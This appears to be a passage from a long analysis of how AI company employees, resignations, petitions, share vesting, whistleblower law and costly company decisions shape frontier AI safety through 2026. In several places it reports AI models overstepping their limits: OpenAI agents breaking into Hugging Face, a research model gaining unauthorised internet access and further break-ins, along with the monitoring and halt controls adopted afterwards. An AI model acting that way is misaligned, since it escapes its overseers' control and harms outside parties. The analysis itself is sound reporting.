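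Kokotajlo got the clearest result because he objected to a document that OpenAI could withdraw in a day and lose almost nothing. Coxon and Robinson objected to the speed of development, on which the companies' revenue depends. Resignations may have more influence than this record suggests, since managers might quietly avoid decisions that would make people leave, and outsiders can't count the decisions they avoid.

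### Whether worried researchers should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public and can do some good with them. But he thinks that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of getting the next model out. He also warns researchers about their own reasoning, writing that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

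LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that won't scheme against people, has received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. That makes it easier for researchers to leave AI companies without leaving the field. Bengio is hiring, so he also stands to benefit if they leave.

The usual reply, as in Hirschman's railway example, is that if everyone who cares about safety leaves, those who care less will run the company. Suppose that 200 researchers would refuse to work on a model that had skipped an important test, and that 150 refusals are enough to prevent the company from training it. If 80 of the researchers resign one at a time and the company replaces them with people who don't mind, the remaining 120 can no longer block the training. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once, though they did it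 to bring back a chief executive.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the person's job. Losing someone like Coxon, who makes models more capable, slows the company somewhat, while losing a safety researcher leaves it with less protection against risk. But safety work can also speed a company up, because a well-behaved model can be sold sooner. If a safety team's work removes one percentage point of risk but allows an earlier release that adds two, the team does more good by leaving.

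The argument is called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander opposes it in a post called *Against SURA*. He favors letting companies that take safety seriously build up a lead, then use it to make their AI safe just before the others catch up. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reasoning that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford delays and extra monitoring. He argues that if the leaders stopped now, companies behind them would catch up and take bigger risks. A technology company that was hiring engineers sponsored Decker's post, though he says this did not influence his views.

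In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that anybody could adopt this plan. Alexander's own older essays recommend methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for everyone, such as force. Racing to build the strongest AI first is of the second kind. If the staff of every company stay because they think theirs should win, the result is the race they all say they fear. Buterin's objection is stronger against people who can't show outsiders why their company is safer than against someone who stays to do a particular piece of safety work and would leave if the company stopped it.

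Researchers can also keep their influence after leaving a company. Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He wants companies to report near misses and to let outsiders check whether they follow their own safety rules. Someone who has worked inside a company knows what to ask for, so a move like his may improve safety at several companies, though it somewhat weakens safety at the one he left.

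A call like Bengio's could work even if few people act on it now. If graduates' teachers and friends come to think badly of anyone who joins a careless company, that company will have to pay more even for graduates who don't care about safety, because they still care what their friends think. Such a norm would also leave fewer people willing to replace an employee who resigns, so resigning would feel less useless.

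### Shares that tie staff to the company

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares that vest over time, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized that company as well. Axios noted that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, presumably long enough for their shares to vest.

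Vested shares also influence employees, whether or not they leave. On Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, employees could sell 10% of their shares, according to Dina. An employee with 100,000 shares held $8.3 million at the listing price and could sell $830,000 worth that day. The value of the other $7.5 million still depended on the share price. If holding back a dangerous model would lower that price by 10%, this employee would lose about $750,000 by persuading the company to do it.

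Cash, by contrast, makes employees less dependent on the company. Someone with $830,000 in the bank can go without a salary for years, and gaining or losing $7.5 million matters little to a person who already has enough. Selling more shares will further weaken employees' financial tie to the company. People who joined Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion also can't expect their shares to multiply as early employees' shares did. So the listing has probably made it easier to resign, but those who stay and keep their shares still have a reason not to argue for a costly delay.

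### Research that needs fewer researchers

Scarce researchers have leverage over an AI company only as long as it needs them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about automating their own work. Anthropic's AI, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts. It led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday.

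People still choose the main directions of research and decide whether to train or release a model. For a while, this could make each of them harder to replace. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human. If 10 people directing agents replace a team of 100, one resignation removes a tenth of the team's human judgment instead of a hundredth. A few senior people would then hold leverage that used to be spread across many employees. They may be the most worried about catastrophic risk, but they are also likely to own the most shares.

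Automation also means that people see less of what happens inside an AI company, and researchers can't resign over something no human saw. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and people read about 50 of them.

Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. Companies benefit from announcing fast progress, though, and people may keep making the final decisions even when agents could. Staff could still lose most of their bargaining power well before full automation. In the earlier example, staff could impose 50 cents per dollar. If automation halved that amount, the selfish company's safety spending would drop from $7.8 billion to $7.0 billion and the risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

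## Petitions, whistleblowing and dismissals

Many worried researchers try to change their company while they still work there, because they could no longer refuse orders if they resigned. Usually someone notices a danger and looks for colleagues who agree, and together they make a demand. Managers then give in, wait for the anger to pass, or punish the people who complained.

### How a private worry becomes a demand

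Months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to a letter from House Democrats described in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Two people can't hold up a release, so a concern like theirs needs more supporters.

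People often wait to see who else signs a petition, because a company can dismiss five employees far more easily than five hundred. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows that a small change in one person's willingness to join can greatly change how many people do. If the first of 100 employees will sign regardless, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on, all 100 end up signing. But if the second employee waits for two signatures instead of one, only the first signs, even though the other 99 are as willing to sign as before.

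Organizers can get around this by collecting names in secret and publishing them together. Organizing across companies also helps. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter opposing US government pressure on AI companies to relax their limits on military use. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.

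Managers then have to decide what the demand is worth to them. Suppose that agreeing would cost the company D. If it refuses, there is a probability q that staff leave or stop cooperating, which would cost it W. A selfish company gives in when

D < q · W

Waiting often works for managers because q falls as people lose interest or move on. Punishing the organizers can also lower q by frightening their colleagues, but it can make those colleagues angry enough to act.

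A company can also break up the team that complains. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article about staff protests in 2024, described companies dissolving such teams and announcing that the work was now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. The leaders of the first two had just left, so OpenAI may have closed those teams because nobody remained to run them.

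### Google and military AI

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next March. A week later it published its AI Principles, which included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

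According to leaked emails, the contract was worth at least $15 million, little more than the hourly revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. But Google's managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Suppose that refusing the demand carried a 50% chance of losing 60 AI specialists, at a cost of $1 million each. The expected loss of $30 million would justify giving up a $15 million contract, but not one worth $250 million a year.

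In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

The protest had less effect outside the company. The Pentagon continued Project Maven, and the data company Palantir took on much of the work. Similarly, if employees persuaded one AI company to abandon a dangerous line of research, a rival could still pursue it.

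In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers, including the one against Maven. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power of scarce, sought-after workers. He was unsure whether more would follow, because both conditions could weaken.

In January 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would cut 12,000 jobs. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, and Google fired about 50 people. The sit-ins disrupted Google's offices, which gave the company a reason to dismiss them that signing a letter would not have. The next month about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. *Time* reported in August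 that they had received no meaningful response.

Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a Google colleague, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. No outsider could enforce the pledge, so it depended on employees' willingness to punish Google for breaking it. Employee opposition to its removal did not reach the scale of the 2018 protests.

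### The right to criticize an employer

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that barred departing OpenAI employees from criticizing the company or mentioning that they had promised not to. When the terms became public, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week of the first report.

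Hardly anyone had to organize for this to happen. Every OpenAI employee with shares had a personal reason to worry about the terms, and OpenAI could not easily recruit people who thought it might take back their pay. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the terms, so D in the inequality above was close to zero and even a small threat was enough.

That June, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter. They objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise their worries only with the companies they were worried about. Six kept their names off the letter, according to The Hill. As Engadget reported, they asked AI companies to make four commitments:

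- not to use agreements that stop staff from criticizing the company over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who voice safety concerns

Companies had more to lose here than in the dispute over exit agreements. An employee who can tell the public about a dangerous model may also reveal how to build it, which would help competitors and perhaps hostile governments. To limit this risk, the signers accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and claimed a right to go public with confidential information only where internal channels had failed. But the employee and the company will often disagree about whether those channels have failed.

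No company publicly adopted the whole list. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and a 2025 California law requires large AI companies to offer an anonymous internal channel. These steps resemble what the 13 signers wanted, though legislators had other reasons to act and the letter's influence is impossible to measure.

### A petition that executives signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world lacks the means to deliberately slow AI development across all companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political means to do so. More than 1,200 people had signed within a day, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, according to a letter that three of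 the company's former researchers published in October.

The signers also included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Google employees wrote to their chief executive in 2018, whereas in 2026 a chief executive joined his employees in writing to the government. The 2026 signers didn't ask any company to slow down.

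The signers' explanation is that no company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On this view, the government is the right body to ask because it can bind every company at once and check that each follows the rules. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause yet, but wanted the option of one.

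This explains why staff did not ask their employers to slow down alone, but not why they asked them for nothing else. They could have asked each company to promise to slow down if its main rivals did, so that none would have to do so alone. They could also have asked for better monitoring of new models during tests, which needs no international agreement. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives had told them that this monitoring was inadequate, but the executives had put the release schedule first.

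A likelier reason is that a milder petition attracts more signatures, especially from executives. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. An executive won't sign a complaint about his own company, and staff risk less by signing if their boss has signed too. Even so, many signers were nervous. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared, and 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous.

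The companies also had something to gain, because rules for everyone would protect a careful company from being overtaken, and employees who take their worries to the US government make fewer demands on their managers. Signing required almost nothing of executives, so it is weak evidence that they would give up profit to protect strangers.

Statements that are easy to sign can still change what happens later. Before July, a researcher who wanted a slowdown might have thought that few colleagues agreed, but afterward everyone in the industry could see that more than a thousand people shared the worry. That makes it easier to organize a more demanding petition next. OpenAI and Anthropic will also find it harder to lobby against a slowdown after publicly saying that the world should be able to carry one out.

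The government's response has been modest. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on September 29 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. It describes the accord as self-policing and reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Amodei and Altman promised in September to slow down, but their companies had already disclosed further break-ins by their own models, so the promises can't be attributed to the petition alone.

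### Which demands staff have won

| Campaign | Demand | People involved | Cost of agreeing | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a military contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signers | At least $15 million, and possibly far more later | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons | Google dropped the promise after less than seven years |
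| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins at two offices | Google's share of $1.2 billion | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract | No concession |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | End military contracts | About 200 signers | Unknown | No meaningful response within three months | No concession |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Let former staff criticize the company | One person who refused to sign, then press coverage | Almost nothing | OpenAI dropped the terms | No known reversal |
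| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Four commitments on criticism and retaliation | 13 signers | Less control over secrets | No company adopted the full list | California has required anonymous channels since January 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government support for the means to slow AI | More than 1,200 signers | Nothing at once | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Too early to judge |

The number of signers explains little about which demands companies met. One person's refusal started the campaign that changed OpenAI's exit agreements, while 200 people at DeepMind got no answer. How much a company had to give up explains more, since the two clear concessions required little of the companies at the time. Six public cases can't prove a rule, and managers may have quietly granted other requests before anyone wrote a petition.

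No campaign by AI employees has yet forced a frontier company to accept a delay or a loss of billions of dollars that its leaders opposed. The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 brought Altman back in four days, but most of the managers and investors also wanted him back.

*Pacing the Frontier* shows that researchers at rival companies share more of a culture on catastrophic risk than they did in 2020, which strengthens one of Belfield's two conditions. The other, bargaining power, may be weakening. Researchers' pay suggests that their power has been high, but AI is beginning to do more of their work. So far they have used that power mainly for demands that cost their employers little. Nothing in the table comes close to the pressure in the earlier invented example, where staff could make a company spend another $1.4 billion on safety by imposing 50 cents of cost for every dollar it withheld.

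### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to examine the breach. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

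OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. At the time, Greenblatt was at Redwood Research, a safety organization that investigated the breach with METR.

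The three told their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and each added an account on social media.

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
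| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak said OpenAI had put nothing in writing. Balesni believes the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

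They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside safety auditors employee-like access, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion with outside researchers and write clear rules for it. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI gave the memo to NPR and said that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

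Both accounts could be partly true. A company whose secrets are worth billions has good reason to object when employees use disappearing messages with an outsider, whatever they discuss. But safety researchers often work with outsiders, and a company can punish critics for breaking a rule that it lets others break. Judging this would require knowing which messages broke which policy, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. Twenty House Democrats requested some of this information on October 29, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

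In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had complained to the board about weak security. He later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for secrets. OpenAI denied that his complaint had led to his dismissal.

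The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Altman had already promised outside auditors such access in September, so the researchers' letter may have changed nothing.

### Whether other employees have gone quiet

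The three researchers say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They probably still know many people at OpenAI, but they are parties to the dispute and left before most of this effect could have appeared. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of internal complaints before and after October. The anonymous signatures on the July petition show that some AI employees, including some at other companies, were already cautious.

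Still, the dismissals probably have some effect even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Its employees don't know exactly what the researchers did wrong, so cautious ones will avoid anything that looks similar, including legitimate conversations with outside experts. Suppose an employee would lose $5 million in unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks that raising a concern with an outside expert carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $50,000. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, her expected loss rises to $250,000.

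Granovetter's example suggests that the harm could extend beyond the employees who are frightened. The employees who talk to outside groups are also the first to sign letters. If a company removes three such people, or persuades them to wait, hundreds of others may never sign. Clear rules about what staff may share would reduce this effect without requiring OpenAI to reveal anything about the three cases.

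### Warnings about dangers that are still legal

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, but mainly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why such laws don't suit AI. Suppose an employee had realized that OpenAI's tests might let a model escape, and had warned a government agency before the model broke into Hugging Face. Weak monitoring of a test isn't clearly illegal, so it is uncertain whether any law would have protected her.

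The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has long covered reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Private employees have narrower protections tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, though New York is an exception among the states in protecting more than reports of illegal acts. American labor law protects employees who campaign together over pay or working conditions, but it may not protect those who protest a product's dangers to the public.

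Anthropic's stock market listing has given its employees one more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic researcher who believed that the company had lied to investors about a safety test could use that law. It wouldn't help a researcher who thought a plan was reckless but believed the company had described it accurately.

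California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering dangers that break no law. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high, because an employee often can't tell in advance how much harm a new model might do.

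SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law itself. The law requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is protected without having to predict a catastrophe. This makes a company's promises more useful to its staff, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less in its framework.

If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps with the hardest part of such cases, because outsiders can rarely tell the real reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against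 a male colleague, which she denies.

But the special protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. And it covers only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Korbak, Balesni and Wang did safety work, but their conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not count as protected reports. They would have a stronger claim if they had warned managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal.

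The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees nationwide. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. The bill would protect reports made inside or outside the company and stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Companies may fear that staff will try to escape discipline by calling any disagreement a danger. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal courts have applied this standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

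Such a law would reduce the financial risk of speaking up but not eliminate it. If the employee with $5 million in unvested shares had an even chance of recovering her whole loss in court, her expected loss would fall from $250,000 to $125,000, and she might wait years for the money. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by August. In late October the House Democrats were still asking Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire employees who share safety information.

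## Revenue and time that companies have given up for safety

Founders' beliefs, boards, customers and staff reduce catastrophic risk only if they change what a company does. A precaution that loses the company money overall is the clearest evidence of concern for strangers. Several AI companies made decisions in 2026 that look costly, but most of these decisions have a plausible commercial explanation.

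### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department told the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

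Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that AI wasn't yet good enough for them, and the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law hadn't caught up with what AI can do.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and every other federal agency from working with it. He also said he might declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain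 risk under two laws.

The courts have split over the measures. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended them in March. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and struck down the order to agencies, the order to contractors and one of the two designations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that they made no difference under the law at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

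The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider ban is not in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

Anthropic's annual sales were running at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. The table compares that figure with what the company stood to lose. The estimate for government sales comes from AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, which summarizes claims Anthropic's executives made in March. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the worst case, losing all business with agencies and defense contractors,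 would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | Up to $100 million a year | About 1% |
| Part of its sales to governments | About $150 million a year | Just under 2% |
| All business with agencies and defense contractors | At least $2 billion in 2026 | At least 22% |

Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit, where it had a reason to make its losses look large. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the financial harm as relatively contained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The full ban lasted only four weeks before Lin suspended it. By September Anthropic said the label had cost it billions in lost business. But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3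 billion, nearly fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. A loss of that size is hard to see in sales that are growing so fast.

Anthropic's motive is better judged by what it expected to lose when it refused than by what it eventually lost. Hegseth had threatened its executives with the wider ban in person, so they knew they could lose far more than one contract. But he had also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting, which gave them reason to hope he would back down. If they saw a one-in-three chance of losing $3 billion, their expected loss was $1 billion, or about a ninth of a year's sales at the time.

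The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. Quartz reported that when OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, people uninstalled ChatGPT at about four times the previous day's rate, and downloads of Claude rose 51% that weekend. However, most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses, and its coding tool was a major cause. Its managers also had little reason to expect new customers from a dispute in which the president accused them of endangering American lives. A stronger commercial explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic wanted to keep its staff. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against the government's pressure, so Anthropic might have lost researchers it couldn't easily replace if it had given in.

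Anthropic has not reversed the decision. It wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it kept fighting after it lost the appeal. But to calm the dispute, Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked internal message, and Anthropic offered the military its models at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement.

This shows that Anthropic was willing to accept a loss for a principle, but the principle is only partly about catastrophic risk. Amodei has warned that AI could enable totalitarian rule, which would be a catastrophe. The immediate concerns, however, were Americans' privacy and weapons that might kill the wrong people. A company could refuse both uses and still spend too little on preventing an engineered pandemic.

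### A hacking model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to the company, the model could find and exploit hidden software flaws better than nearly any human expert. Anthropic instead let selected partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, use it to improve their own security, and committed $100 million to the program, about 0.3% of its annualized revenue of $30 billion at the time. It gave up more by not selling the model to everyone else, though outsiders can't estimate how much.

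This decision concerned catastrophic risk more directly than the Pentagon dispute did, because a model like this could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids. Anthropic also restricted the model before criminals had used it. But its largest customers run the software that the model could break into, so the restriction protected them as well as other people. Quartz noted that some people were skeptical because warnings about a model's power are also good advertising, and Anthropic was reportedly discussing a stock market listing at the time.

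The restraint was brief. By July, Nolan reported, a later model, Mythos 5, had been released, and the government had suspended access to it under export controls and then restored it. The government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither the suspension nor the delay is evidence of motive, because the companies had little choice.

### OpenAI's pauses after the July breach

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved. Several outside experts thought the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. According to Nolan, OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

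On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

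OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pauses, so it gave up time rather than immediate revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that its sales were running at more than $40 billion a year. If those sales were doubling every year, and the 11-day pause in September delayed all of that growth by 11 days, OpenAI would sell about 2% less over the following year, a loss of roughly $1.2 billion. The actual loss was probably smaller, because researchers could do other work during the pause. The August pause covered only some training, so it presumably cost less per day.

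A selfish company might well have paused too, to reassure customers who let its agents into their networks. OpenAI, which has delayed its stock market listing, also had investors to reassure. If another, worse breach would cost OpenAI $100 billion, the September pause was worth $1.2 billion if it lowered the chance of one by 1.2 percentage points.

A company that pauses after an accident is mostly fixing what went wrong. Before the breach, OpenAI's executives heard two employees warn about weak monitoring but put the release schedule first. The breach gave them reason to think the danger was greater than they had believed, which would make even a selfish company more careful. They could therefore have paused in August without caring any more about strangers than they had in the spring.

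The September pause shows a little more foresight, because OpenAI stopped everything after a failure less serious than a break-in, but it also suggests that the August pause hadn't solved the problem. The launch that OpenAI canceled in October is better evidence of foresight, because the model failed the company's own safety tests before it reached customers. But a model that failed those tests might have been hard to sell anyway.

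Both pauses were short, and OpenAI resumed training after each. The lasting restrictions matter more. Training without live internet access may make it harder to teach a model to use the internet well, and that disadvantage may last long after OpenAI has made up the lost eleven days. If OpenAI relaxes this restriction when a competitor pulls ahead, that decision will be better evidence of its priorities than the pause was.

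### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made on this test.

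The loss of ability is easier to state here than for most safety measures, but there is no public estimate of the revenue Moonshot lost, which was probably small. By December 3 the model led all open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) on an independent index described in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Security firms that attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses may have wanted the missing skills, but most buyers have no use for them. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to avoid blame for a major attack.

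Moonshot's choice to leave dangerous material out of the training data makes more sense for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on its maker's computers. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't block their requests or close their accounts. Filtering the training data is one of the few precautions that still have some effect, although people with enough skill and computing power can train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded, but it could restore the material in its next model, and it is too early to know whether it will.

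Even with the material removed, the new model is far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot gave up a sixth of the improvement and published the weights. To avoid increasing the danger at all, it would have had to give up nearly all of the improvement or keep the weights private.

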